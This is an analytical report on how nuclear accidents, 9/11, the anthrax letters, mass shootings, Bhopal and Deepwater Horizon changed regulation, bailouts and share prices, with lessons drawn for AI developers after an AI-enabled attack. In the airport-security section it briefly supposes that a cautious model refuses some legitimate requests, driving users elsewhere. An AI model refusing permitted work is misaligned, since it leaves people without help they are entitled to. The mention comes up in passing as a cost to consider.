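Her most useful finding may be how long the damage lasted. Chernobyl's effect ended in China by 1995, in India by 1999 and in South Korea by 2005, and she could find no effect in Japan. It persisted through 2009 in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Mexico and South Africa. It also appeared to persist in France, but France already had about as many reactors as it could use. If AI followed the same pattern, developers in countries that badly wanted the technology would recover in a decade or two, which is a very long time for a company with debts.

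### Democracies and the timing of the slump

In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) reached a different conclusion about the United States. They compared yearly growth in the number of operating reactors in 34 countries before and after Chernobyl. Overall, the average yearly increase fell by between 0.3 and 0.7 reactors per country, depending on which other factors they took into account. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, it fell by between 0.7 and 1.2. In the other countries, it did not fall in the simplest comparison and fell by about 0.3 in the others.

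The number of US reactors kept rising steeply after 1979 and leveled off after 1986, so Makarin and colleagues treated Three Mile Island as a minor setback and Chernobyl as the turning point. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) also concluded that Three Mile Island had surprisingly little effect on construction.

The number of operating reactors reflects decisions made years earlier. Most of the reactors that the NRC licensed in the 1980s had received construction permits in the mid-1970s. With no new orders after 1978, the US total was certain to level off once utilities finished the plants already under way, even without the Chernobyl accident. Chernobyl may have prevented a revival, but it cannot explain why utilities ordered nothing during the eight years before it. The accident at Three Mile Island might explain this, along with weak demand and high interest rates.

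A similar problem affects the worldwide figures. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that about 20 new reactors a year came online in the 15 years before the accident, but only four a year five years after it. Reactors took at least five years to build, so construction of many of the missing ones would have had to start before Chernobyl. The article also cites slower growth in electricity use and high construction costs as causes. Oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s too, which made alternatives to oil less attractive.

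Makarin and colleagues estimated that the world has 389 fewer reactors because of Chernobyl. They multiplied their lowest estimate of the decline, 0.301 reactors per country per year, by 34 countries and 38 years. The calculation assumes that countries would otherwise have kept adding reactors at the old pace until 2024, however many they already had. The result is not a fair measure of the industry's losses from the backlash, because it includes reactors that nobody would have ordered anyway.

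The fall was concentrated in democracies, which is the more interesting finding for AI. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the research, attributed the fall to longer construction delays in democracies. Makarin and colleagues argued that voters and interest groups there can keep protesting after a plant has won approval, so regulators cannot promise not to change the requirements. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, where they would face the same difficulty.

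### Opponents who stood to gain

Fear of radiation was only part of the explanation. Coal and oil companies had been losing business to nuclear power, and Makarin and colleagues looked for signs that these companies took advantage of Chernobyl.

One study compared votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress from 1979 to 2014 with the donations each member received from fossil-fuel companies. Before Chernobyl, members did not become less likely to support nuclear power when they received more of this money. After the accident they did, mainly in close votes. Fossil-fuel companies also increased their donations relative to other companies, by about 40 percent in the 1986 election cycle and 49 percent over the following decade, though both estimates are statistically weak. Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles after it,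 even though the companies did not buy more advertising.

In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, those members gave about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than their colleagues. The average for all members was 0.02. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. Ten percent of the anti-nuclear speeches in the data mentioned Chernobyl, and 43 percent mentioned coal.

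None of this proves that donors or unions changed policy. Companies may have given money to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power, and Parliament rarely voted on the subject. Makarin and colleagues claimed only that the results are consistent with their hypothesis. Still, an accident is plausibly more useful to people who already have other reasons to oppose a technology. AI has such opponents, including workers who fear for their jobs and towns that do not want data centers. After an attack, they could argue for restrictions that have little to do with preventing another one, and a developer's safeguards against misuse would not help it comply with those restrictions.

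### Dread and the meaning of an accident

The Three Mile Island accident had no detectable health effects, yet about 144,000 people left their homes. After it, one survey found for the first time that more Americans opposed building new reactors than favored it. The psychologist Paul Slovic offered an explanation in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He found that people judge a hazard partly by how unfamiliar it is and partly by how much they dread it, meaning how uncontrollable and catastrophic it seems. Nuclear power scored high on both, and the public considered it far more dangerous than experts did.

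Slovic also argued that an accident has a signal value, which depends on what people think it reveals about the future. A train wreck that kills many people may change little because people already understand trains, while a small accident in a poorly understood system can look like a warning of something much worse. At Three Mile Island, the signal was that a minor mechanical failure could melt a reactor core, which the industry and its regulators had considered almost impossible.

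People could also take an AI-enabled attack as a strong signal of further danger, since few understand what the models can do. Nuclear experts could tell the public that its fears were exaggerated. AI developers would lack that defense, because some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the people who build it.

A severe nuclear accident does not always lead to a backlash. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet military site near Kyshtym. The accident is rated as more severe than Three Mile Island on the international scale, but Csereklyei noted that it received very little coverage in either the Soviet Union or the West. The Swiss accident of 1969 has the same rating as Three Mile Island, and she found no sign that it reduced reactor construction worldwide. People remember the three famous accidents largely because of what followed them, so an estimate of the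 chance of a backlash based on those three alone will probably be too high.

### Accidents in other countries

After Chernobyl, the owners of American reactors pointed out that theirs had containment buildings and a completely different design, but this did little to reduce opposition. In a poll the month after the accident, 78 percent of respondents opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States. Chernobyl was also the main reason the governor of Massachusetts refused to cooperate over the Seabrook plant. Germany later closed its reactors because of a nuclear accident caused by a tsunami in Japan. No American utility could have prevented Chernobyl, however much it spent, and an American AI developer would be equally unable to prevent an attack that used a foreign company's model.

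Csereklyei found no clear relationship between a capital's distance from Chernobyl and how long the effect lasted in that country. Within Sweden, however, Mehic (2020) found in *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* that voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to support the anti-nuclear Green Party.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Delay was ruinous for nuclear power because each plant took so long to build and earned nothing until it opened. A developer can train a model in months and start selling it soon afterward. AI companies have enormous commitments to data centers and chips, but they can use the same machines to serve existing models while they wait for permission to release a new one. They are worse off than utilities were in that they have no captive customers to bill for losses. Koomey and Hultman quoted Peter Bradford's argument that utilities' customers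 had traditionally carried the risk of cost overruns and canceled plants, until competitive power markets shifted it to investors.

The backlash also affected future reactors much more than existing ones, at least outside Italy, Germany and Japan. Polls after Three Mile Island showed that Americans did not want to close existing plants. World nuclear capacity kept growing after Chernobyl, but more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). For AI, the closest equivalent would be a ban on training new models that still let developers sell their old ones.

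Such a ban might not make people safer. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and older reactors have more accidents. They also estimated that building fewer reactors led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution. But they warned against taking the number literally, and they could not calculate how many meltdowns the slowdown had prevented. A halt to new AI models could likewise keep less secure ones in use, if the newer models would have been better at refusing attackers' requests.

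Businesses that rely on AI have no substitute as ready as coal and gas were for nuclear power. Countries that lacked a good alternative to nuclear power tended to keep using it, even when they had suffered most. Ukraine still gets more than half of its electricity from reactors, according to the Kennan Institute. The newly independent country desperately needed the power, and people struggling to buy food had little time for protest, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*. Fortune reported that France has responded to recent gas shortages by extending the lives of its nuclear plants.

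Governments also did not have to worry that a rival would gain a military advantage by building more power stations. Armies kept their own nuclear programs, although the Soviet Union had designed the Chernobyl-type reactor to produce plutonium for weapons as well as electricity, which made it less safe. AI developers sell similar models to businesses and armed forces, so it would be harder to restrict one use without affecting the other.

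## What governments did to industries whose products were used in attacks

A misuse catastrophe would have more in common with attacks that turned an industry's product into a weapon than with the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Attackers in the United States have used airliners, guns and bacteria that laboratories study. Governments responded with new rules in some of these cases, but they also gave the industries money or protected them from lawsuits.

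### Cash, credit and a limit on lawsuits

After hijackers used four airliners in the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government shut down commercial aviation for two and a half days. Congress agreed to compensate the industry for this moratorium in the *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001), which President Bush signed eleven days after the attacks.

The act provided $5 billion in cash to cover airlines' losses from the grounding and other losses the attacks caused before the end of the year. Each airline could collect up to the amount it had lost or an amount based on its share of the industry's capacity, whichever was less. Payments did not depend on how well an airline had screened its passengers. The government had paid out $4.6 billion by August 2003, according to *Aviation Assistance* (2003), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The major airlines recovered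 about 73 percent of the $5.6 billion they claimed.

Congress also authorized up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, which commit the government to repay a lender if the borrower cannot. Airlines that used them had to freeze the pay of most employees earning more than $300,000, and the government could demand a share of later gains. The Air Transportation Stabilization Board, made up of senior officials, decided who qualified. Only six airlines obtained guaranteed loans, with guarantees worth about $1.6 billion in total, according to the board's *recent activity* log. The board turned down United Airlines in 2002 and again in 2004. Even so, the trade newsletter Aviation Strategy argued that no US airline could have raised cash commercially after the attacks if the guarantees had not been available.

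The protection from lawsuits may have been worth more than the cash. Damages for thousands of deaths and the destruction of the World Trade Center could have bankrupted an airline, so Congress limited each airline's liability for the attacks to the amount of its insurance. It also set up a fund for the injured and the families of the dead. They could claim money without proving negligence, but could not both accept it and sue an airline (Congressional Research Service, *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001*). Taxpayers eventually put about $7 billion into the fund.

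Congress also limited airlines' liability for further attacks. For the next 180 days, the secretary of transportation could certify that an airline was "a victim of an act of terrorism," in which case the airline would owe third parties no more than $100 million and the government would pay the rest. Congress later moved this provision into the permanent transportation code through its *Airline War Risk Insurance Legislation*.

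After the September 11 attacks, insurers canceled the airlines' coverage for war and terrorism, then offered less coverage at a much higher price. GAO found that the major airlines' combined premiums rose from about $12 million a year to more than $700 million. The government began selling the insurance itself and provided $113 billion of coverage to 71 airlines. Even if legislators did nothing, an AI developer could face a similar jump in premiums after an attack.

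### The federal takeover of airport security

Before the September 11 attacks, airlines and airports were responsible for screening, and private companies supplied the staff. X-ray operators averaged about twelve hours of training, according to *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007). In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over screening. By the end of 2002 the TSA had 56,000 screeners, compared with about 16,200 private ones before the attacks, and gave them more than a hundred hours of training. It also had to screen every checked bag, whereas only 5 percent had been screened before.

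Passengers and taxpayers paid for most of this. Congress made airlines collect $2.50 from each passenger for a one-way nonstop trip, or $5 for a trip with stops. It also let the TSA charge airlines a fee based on what they had spent on screening in 2000. Industry estimates had put that spending at $1 billion. The airlines reported a total of $319 million once their fees depended on the figures, according to GAO's *Aviation Fees* (2005). GAO estimated the total at $448 million, and the TSA raised the fees of 34 airlines as a result.

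In fiscal 2004 the TSA collected $1.6 billion from passengers and $283 million from airlines (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2006). Airlines paid an average of $373 million a year from 2004 to 2013 (Federal Register, 2014), equivalent to about 0.6 percent of the industry's annual domestic revenue at the time of the takeover. Congress then abolished the airlines' fee and raised the passenger fee to $5.60 each way. Taxpayers still covered roughly 40 percent of the costs, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Increase the Passenger Fee for Aviation Security*. Airlines probably also bore some of the passenger fee, because weak demand made it hard to add the full amount to ticket prices.

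The fee on airlines stayed tied to what each had spent on screening in 2000, so an airline that had skimped owed less than a more careful one of the same size. Airlines that entered the market after 2000 owed nothing. An AI law that based fees on past safety spending would also fail to reward past care.

### What fear and inconvenience cost the airlines

The cash grants covered losses only until the end of 2001, but many travelers stayed away for longer. Ito and Lee (2005), in *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks on U.S. Airline Demand*, used monthly data from 1986 to November 2003 to estimate how much Americans would have flown domestically without the attacks. They adjusted for factors including the season, unemployment, fuel prices, the growth of discount airlines, wars and the SARS epidemic. Their model combined a lasting drop in travel with a temporary shock that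 shrank with the square of time, so the shock was a quarter as large in October as in September, and a ninth as large in November.

They found that the temporary shock cut travel by about 31 percent in September 2001 and by less than 1 percent five months later. The lasting drop was about 7.4 percent and showed no sign of shrinking by the end of the data. Fares per mile fell by about 10 percent. Together, these declines imply that airlines lost about a sixth of their domestic revenue. If airlines had only cut flights, fares should have risen, so the fall in both travel and fares suggests that people had become less willing to fly.

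The decline seems to have been much smaller outside the United States. *Effects of Large-Scale Violent Events on the Demand for International Scheduled Air Traffic* examined 443 airlines and found that September 11 had only a small effect on the industry worldwide.

The lasting drop in air travel that Ito and Lee estimated reflects both fear of another attack and dislike of the new security procedures. Between the year before the attacks and the year ending in June 2003, the number of passengers fell by 26 percent on trips of less than 250 miles, but by only about 1 percent on trips of more than 2,000 miles. Ito and Lee took this as evidence that airport delays mattered, since a long wait removes much of the advantage of flying a short distance. But fear of flying could produce the same pattern, because people can drive 200 miles much more easily than 2,000. A weak economy had also reduced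 business travel.

Blalock and colleagues isolated the effect of one security measure, the screening of all checked bags. Airports introduced it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had started with those that had not. New York's Kennedy airport, for example, started in October 2002, and Atlanta around the end of the year. If Kennedy lost passengers relative to Atlanta in between, screening was a possible cause. To check for other local causes, the researchers also counted passengers changing planes, who took the same flights but did not go through screening at that airport.

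Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting their trips by about 6 percent at all airports and 9 percent at the fifty busiest. It had no detectable effect on the number changing planes. For trips of less than 500 miles from the busiest airports, the reduction was about 16 percent. Replacing private passenger screeners with federal ones made little difference.

Blalock and colleagues calculated that baggage screening cost airlines about $1.1 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2002, roughly 11 percent of what the industry estimated it had lost because of the attacks in the last quarter of 2001. They assumed that every airport screened bags for the whole quarter, but 33 of the fifty busiest started only in its last six weeks, so the figure is better understood as the cost of a full quarter of screening. They could not measure how long the loss lasted, because by 2003 every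 airport had screening and there was no comparison group. They expected the loss to fade as airports improved their equipment.

Security procedures probably caused a substantial part of the lasting 7.4 percent loss, but subtracting this 6 percent from it doesn't give a precise estimate of the part caused by fear. Travel had stopped recovering by the middle of 2002, before most of the busiest airports screened all their bags, and Ito and Lee found no evidence that the gap grew afterward. Fear may have faded while the inconvenience increased, or their adjustment for the Iraq War may have absorbed some of the effect of screening.

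An AI developer could similarly lose more from annoyed customers than from the direct cost of complying with a law. Identity checks would slow people down, and a cautious model would refuse some legitimate requests, so some customers might switch to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards. Some travelers made a similar switch after September 11, driving to avoid airport security. Blalock and colleagues estimated that about 129 more people died on the roads in one quarter as a result, although this figure depends on the same assumption about when screening began.

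### Why Congress rescued the airlines

Many people saw the airlines as victims. They had lost passengers, crews and planes, and one senator, quoted in the Congressional Record (2001), called the attacks a tragedy "that was not any fault of theirs." This was generous, because airlines had been responsible for the screening the hijackers got through. Congress rescued the airlines without waiting to find out how much they were to blame. It set up the commission to investigate the attacks in November 2002, more than a year after the rescue, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*.

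An AI developer would find it harder to present itself as a victim. The attackers would probably be its users, and the attack would leave its model and staff unharmed. Sympathy would be more likely if the attackers had stolen the model or tampered with it, as someone did with Tylenol capsules in 1982, but critics would still ask why the company had not protected it better. A developer might have a stronger claim to compensation if the government halted its business because of an attack that used a competitor's model, since much of the airlines' compensation covered losses from the government's own order.

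The economy also needed air travel. In a speech that November, *State Of the U.S. Commercial Airline Industry and Possible Issues for Congressional Consideration*, Walker (2001) called a stable and competitive aviation industry a national interest. Walker led GAO and was a nonvoting member of the loan board. He said the industry had been running major operating losses before the attacks, and he wanted airlines that applied for guarantees to show that they had been viable until then and could repay the money. The government was trying to preserve air travel rather than save every airline. It supported air travel again in 2020, when the first of three laws provided $32 billion to help passenger and cargo carriers and their contractors meet their payrolls (Congressional Budget Office, 2026).

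Businesses that depend on AI would want it to stay available too, and a large developer's failure would hurt its lenders and suppliers. This is probably the best reason to expect a rescue. But it applies much less to a single developer whose customers could switch to a competitor. The government could also keep the data centers running under new owners and let the shareholders lose everything.

Finally, the government could take over the task that had failed. Federal employees could run passenger screening checkpoints without changing how airlines flew their planes, and once they did, the airlines were no longer responsible for screening. Much of what prevents the misuse of AI is harder to separate from the product. Government staff could test models before release or check the identities of customers who wanted access to dangerous capabilities, but they could not easily take over training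 models to refuse harmful requests. Developers would therefore still be open to blame for the next attack.

If developers expect a rescue, the threat of a backlash gives them less incentive to invest in safeguards. In the earlier example, a developer stood to lose $100 billion, so a safeguard that cut its risk by one percentage point was worth $1 billion to it. If the developer expected to recover 73 percent of its loss, the share of their claimed losses that the major airlines recovered, the safeguard would be worth only $270 million. The airlines fared much worse over the longer term, however. The grants did not cover the revenue they lost after 2001, and both United and US Airways had filed for bankruptcy by 2003.

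### Dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, killing five people. A 1996 law already regulated how laboratories transferred anthrax and other dangerous organisms. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation and Decision Making* describes how Congress tightened control after the attacks. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 restricted who could have access to the organisms, and a 2002 bioterrorism law strengthened government oversight.

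The scientists Casadevall and Relman suggested that the rules could hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable, according to *Pathogen Security*. But Graber reported in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the Bush administration also increased funding for work on the regulated organisms. The government wanted fewer people to have access to anthrax and more research on how to defend against it.

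Dias and colleagues studied the laws' combined effect in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They examined papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the laws, who wrote them, and which organizations worked together. The field grew after 2002, new researchers joined it, and more organizations collaborated. However, the laws restricted some work with other countries, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act have measurable impacts on scientific research*.

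Research also became more expensive. Scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per million dollars of US funding before 2002, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), and three afterward, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. The researchers estimated that the cost of this kind of work rose roughly two- to fivefold.

The new rules probably did not cause all of that increase. If funding rises tenfold and the number of papers triples, each dollar produces 70 percent fewer papers even if the rules stay the same. A surge of money may go to less productive projects, or to buildings and vaccine development that lead to few papers. Dias and colleagues showed that the field became less efficient by this measure, but they did not show how much of the loss came from background checks and paperwork.

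A laboratory with a large new grant could still gain overall, while one without a grant had to meet the same requirements with no extra money. The same could happen to AI developers if an attack led governments to spend more on AI for defense, as some analysts predict. A company that won defense contracts could gain more from the response than it lost to new rules, so the prospect of a backlash would not make it more careful.

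*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the pathogen rules cover manufactured genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but not shorter sequences of concern. An AI law written in response to one attack could likewise fail to cover the method used in the next.

### Looser gun laws after mass shootings

An attack can also lead legislators to remove restrictions. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compares state gun legislation in the year after a mass shooting with legislation in other years. The data cover more than 20,000 gun bills and nearly 3,200 laws from all 50 states between 1990 and 2014.

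Luca and colleagues found that legislators introduced about 15 percent more gun bills after a mass shooting in their state. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled. An earlier version of the research, quoted in Mother Jones' *After Mass Shootings, Republicans Pass Laws to Loosen Gun Restrictions*, put the increase at 115 percent. The researchers found no significant effect on the number of laws passed under Democratic control, and no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions.

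The doubling probably amounted to only an extra law or two, since the average state passed about two and a half gun laws of any kind each year. Still, gun laws in these states became looser after shootings, not stricter. Supporters of looser laws often argue that armed bystanders can stop an attacker, and a shooting gives them an occasion to make that case.

National opinion on guns predicted poorly what legislators would do. Poliquin wrote in 2022 that most Americans supported a ban on assault weapons, yet none of the 30 states with Republican-controlled legislatures had one. A senator who supported such a ban could lose voters needed for reelection. Local officials can also resist laws that pass. According to UCLA Anderson Review, more than 400 cities and towns adopted resolutions opposing the enforcement of new gun restrictions.

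Gun makers have also won protection from lawsuits. Cities began suing them in the late 1990s over the cost of gun violence, and shooting victims sued too. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that others commit with their guns. Its exceptions include suits over defective guns and suits against companies that knowingly break laws on sales or marketing. The families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception to sue Remington, which made the rifle used there. Remington's insurers agreed in 2022 to pay $73 million.

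Congress gave victims another source of compensation when it limited the airlines' liability, but the gun law provided none. A similar law for AI would remove much of the threat of damages. Developers might find it easier to get such a law after an attack if they could persuade legislators that lawsuits threatened a technology the country needed for its defense.

Gun makers have a political advantage that AI developers may lack, because millions of voters own guns and many consider owning one a right. More people use AI, but there is little sign that they would vote to protect the companies that make it. Hostility to AI also comes from both parties, so developers could not count on friendly legislatures in half the country. This could change if one party came to see restrictions on AI as a threat to national security or personal freedom.

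### What separated punishment from rescue and protection

Airports and laboratories both faced much stricter rules after the attacks, even though the attacks were crimes and not accidents. Governments also funded the work they needed to continue, such as air travel and vaccine research. Most countries needed new reactors less urgently. Need seems to explain the airline rescue better than the airlines' innocence does, since Congress helped them before anyone had investigated their part in the failure.

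The cost to a company also depended on how directly the new rules affected its product. Airlines could keep flying the same planes after the government took over airport checkpoints, while the safety rules that followed Three Mile Island applied to the reactors. Gun makers received protection without stricter rules because they had organized supporters and a sympathetic party in power.

AI resembles air travel in how much its customers depend on it, but its safeguards are built into the product, like a nuclear reactor's. If governments respond similarly to an AI-enabled attack, they will probably tighten the rules for AI developers while helping the industry stay in business. That help would not necessarily protect a developer if the attackers had used its model, because the government could rescue the industry without rescuing that company.

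These cases all come from one country and involved products that people already understood. Congress endorsed $3 billion of spending on airline safety and security in 2001 to "restore public confidence in the airline industry," and travelers could see the new screeners. After an AI-enabled attack, legislators would have nothing as visible to show the public that a model had become safer, so they might find a halt easier to explain.

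## What share prices show about losses to a firm's competitors

After a disaster, governments often impose rules that also cover companies that had no part in it. Share prices offer an estimate of how much those companies lose. If investors expect one firm's failure to bring costly regulation to its whole industry, they should pay less for the other firms' shares as soon as they hear the news.

### How an event study works

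An event study estimates how news changed a firm's share price beyond general market movement. Researchers first use a period before the event to find out how the share normally moves with the market. In the simplest version,

expected return = a + b × market return

where a is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and b (called beta) measures how strongly the share responds to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns for several days, because investors may need time to understand what has happened.

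Suppose a developer's alpha is zero and its beta is 1.5. The day after an attack that used a competitor's model, the market falls 2 percent and the developer's shares fall 7 percent. The expected return was −3 percent, so the abnormal return is −4 percent. If the developer was worth $1 trillion, the news cost its shareholders about $40 billion.

That $40 billion understates the cost of a backlash unless investors are sure that one is coming. A 4 percent fall could reflect a certain loss of 4 percent of the company's value or a 10 percent chance of losing 40 percent. If investors already expected strict rules, the price would fall only by the further losses the attack led them to expect.

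Event studies usually cover a few days or weeks, because other news obscures the effect over longer periods. They miss the cost of a regulation that arrives years later, unless investors foresaw it. They also cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive on the same day, or measure losses at a company with no publicly traded shares. Anthropic did not file to sell shares to the public until October 2026, so no event study can measure what the Hugging Face break-in cost it that July.

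Spillovers, the harm that one firm's failure does to others in its industry, can also make losses harder to measure from share prices. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) warn in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* that researchers often compare a firm with an index of its own industry, which the same news may have moved. If an attack cut every AI developer's value by 4 percent, comparing any one of them with the others would show no loss.

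### Utilities after nuclear accidents

In *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1983), Bowen, Castanias and Daley studied 83 American electric utilities. According to Aktar's *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* (2005), the utilities' shares had lost an average of 4 percent five weeks after the accident. The loss was 6.6 percent for utilities with at least 20 percent nuclear capacity and 6.9 percent for those whose reactors came from Babcock & Wilcox, which had also built the damaged reactor.

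Hill and Schneeweis (1983) studied monthly returns for 64 utilities, 34 of which had nuclear plants. Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), in *The effect of the Japan 2011 disaster on nuclear and alternative energy*, report that the nuclear utilities had significant losses in the month of the accident and the month after, while the others' losses were not statistically significant. A 1986 study by Barrett, Heuson and Kolb found that after the accident investors demanded a higher risk premium on all electric utilities' bonds, especially those of nuclear utilities.

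Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983) disagreed in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*. They followed weekly returns for 60 weeks after the accident and concluded that it had a negligible effect on other utilities, nuclear or not. But their test was probably too weak to detect a loss of 4 percent. The variability they reported suggests that chance alone could easily move the nuclear group's return by 15 percent in either direction over that period. After allowing for changes in risk, they found no statistically significant loss even at General Public Utilities, the plant's owner, which had cut its dividend and warned of bankruptcy.

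Chernobyl also hurt American utilities. Aktar found that 99 utilities lost an average of 2.1 percent over three days, or more than $7 billion in total. The losses varied widely:

| Type of utility | Number | Three-day abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear capacity | 37 | −0.2% (not significant) |
| Less than 20% nuclear | 11 | −1.6% |
| 20% to 40% nuclear | 13 | −1.9% |
| More than 40% nuclear | 6 | −2.6% |
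| Building a nuclear plant | 27 | −4.5% |
| Past trouble or pending cases with regulators | 17 | −5.6% |

Utilities in both of the last two groups lost the most, probably because they still needed something from regulators, such as an operating license or permission to charge customers for a new plant. By the same logic, an attack that used a competitor's model would cost a developer more if the developer was waiting for approval of a new model than if its best model was already on sale.

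After Chernobyl, utilities with more people living near their reactors did not lose significantly more share value than other utilities. Aktar took this as a sign that investors did not expect stricter regulation to fall mainly on the plants where an accident would do the most harm. If the investors were right, a backlash against AI could likewise impose heavy costs even on a developer whose models posed little danger.

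After Fukushima, shares in Japan's nuclear utilities lost an average of 9.9 percent in a week. Ferstl and colleagues found that without Tepco, the plant's owner, the average loss was only 3.0 percent, which implies that Tepco's abnormal return was about −65 percent. American nuclear utilities had no significant loss.

On April 13, 2011, investors learned that the Japanese government might cap Tepco's liability and make other utilities help pay compensation. Every nuclear utility in the sample except Tepco had a significant loss that day. A government could likewise charge the whole AI industry to compensate the victims of an AI-enabled attack if the responsible developer could not pay.

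### Chemical accidents before and after Bhopal

Major nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether an industry becomes more sensitive to failures after a crisis, so Barnett and King tested this with chemical accidents, which are much more common. They searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 for fires, explosions and leaks, and kept 92 accidents that injured or killed someone and did not coincide with other major company news. They measured the five-day abnormal returns of other companies with chemical operations, for a total of 30,751 observations from 735 firms.

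The average accident injured three or four employees and reduced the responsible firm's value by about 1.4 percent. Other firms in the same line of chemical business lost about 0.15 percent. If an employee died, the responsible firm lost a further 2.6 percent and the others lost a further 0.83 percent.

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King excluded the leak as too extreme and looked at whether ordinary accidents did more harm to other chemical firms afterward. Before Bhopal, the average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. From 1985 to 1989 the drop was about 1.1 percent. After 1989, when the industry's trade association had started a program called Responsible Care, there was almost no drop.

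In the regression behind these figures, returns were 0.75 percentage points higher before Bhopal than in the late 1980s, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.32. They were 1.02 points higher after Responsible Care began (standard error 0.15). Both differences remained after adjusting for company size and the industries involved.

The evidence that Bhopal made the industry more sensitive is weaker than it appears from these figures. Only 4 percent of the observations date from before Bhopal. They cover about four accidents, assuming the average number of firms per accident, and observations from the same accident are not independent because firms' shares tend to move together in any given week. The shortage of earlier data also weakens the support for economic models in which each further failure costs an industry more than the last.

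The later improvement was mainly limited to accidents at firms that belonged to Responsible Care. Once the program began, an accident at a member did about 1.1 percentage points less harm to other firms. When Barnett and King accounted for this, the general improvement shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.27 points. Members were no better protected than other firms when an accident happened elsewhere, so competitors outside the program shared the benefit of the members' efforts.

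Barnett and King thought the program worked by reassuring people. Members gave thousands of plant tours, explained their risks to local officials and coordinated their response to accidents. Barnett and King did not measure this outreach directly. But if reassurance was enough to limit the shared loss, whether or not the plants became safer, AI developers that fear a backlash might also find it cheaper to reassure people than to prevent attacks.

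### The drilling moratorium after Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and started an oil spill. On May 28 the Obama administration ordered a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, which also applied to companies that had nothing to do with the accident. A judge lifted the moratorium on June 22, and the administration issued a new one on July 12.

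Because more than five weeks passed between the explosion and the first moratorium, researchers can estimate their effects on share prices separately. *The Oil Industry's Stock Price Responses to Events Surrounding the Deepwater Horizon* (Hunsader, Javine and Dickens, 2012) does so for six parts of the oil industry, excluding five companies involved in the accident. Drilling companies gained about 1.1 percent after the explosion, perhaps because investors expected them to win business from the firms involved, though the result is statistically weak. They lost about 2.1 percent when the moratorium began. Makers of machinery and equipment did not react significantly to the explosion but lost about 4.4 percent over the two moratorium announcements. Refiners and pipeline companies did not lose significantly after either announcement.

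The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Drillers with operations in the Gulf lost significantly more than those without, as one would expect. But the reported loss for drillers as a whole is larger than the loss for either group, which cannot be right. Hunsader and colleagues also concluded that the moratorium harmed other firms more than it harmed the five involved in the accident. This is doubtful, because their estimates imply that the shares of those five, which included BP and Halliburton, hardly moved with the market.

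They found no significant loss at the five companies in the two days after the explosion, before anyone knew how much oil was leaking. By April 30 BP had lost about $25 billion in market value, or 12 percent, according to VoxEU's *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* The disaster eventually cost BP almost $54 billion, according to *The market's reaction to unexpected, catastrophic events* (Humphrey, Carter and Simkins, 2016). An event study covering only the first two days would have missed nearly all of these losses.

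Other research also suggests that investors distinguished between oil companies. Humphrey and colleagues found abnormal returns on most of the dates of important news, and rejected the idea that the share prices of all oil and gas firms had reacted alike. Heflin and Wallace, in *The BP Oil Spill*, found no share price reaction for oil and gas firms as a whole, but a significant loss for those with offshore operations in US waters. In that group, firms that had told investors more about environmental risks lost less. Sabet, Cam and Heaney (2012), in *Share market reaction to the BP oil spill*, suggested that the moratorium was perhaps the most damaging response to the disaster, and found that it hurt a range of companies in the industry.

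For AI, this suggests that losses would depend heavily on what a new rule covered. A halt to training new models might do little harm to a company that only resells access to existing ones. It could be very costly for chipmakers and data center builders, whose position is much like that of the equipment makers in 2010. These companies would have a financial reason to want safer models, but developers would make most decisions about safeguards.

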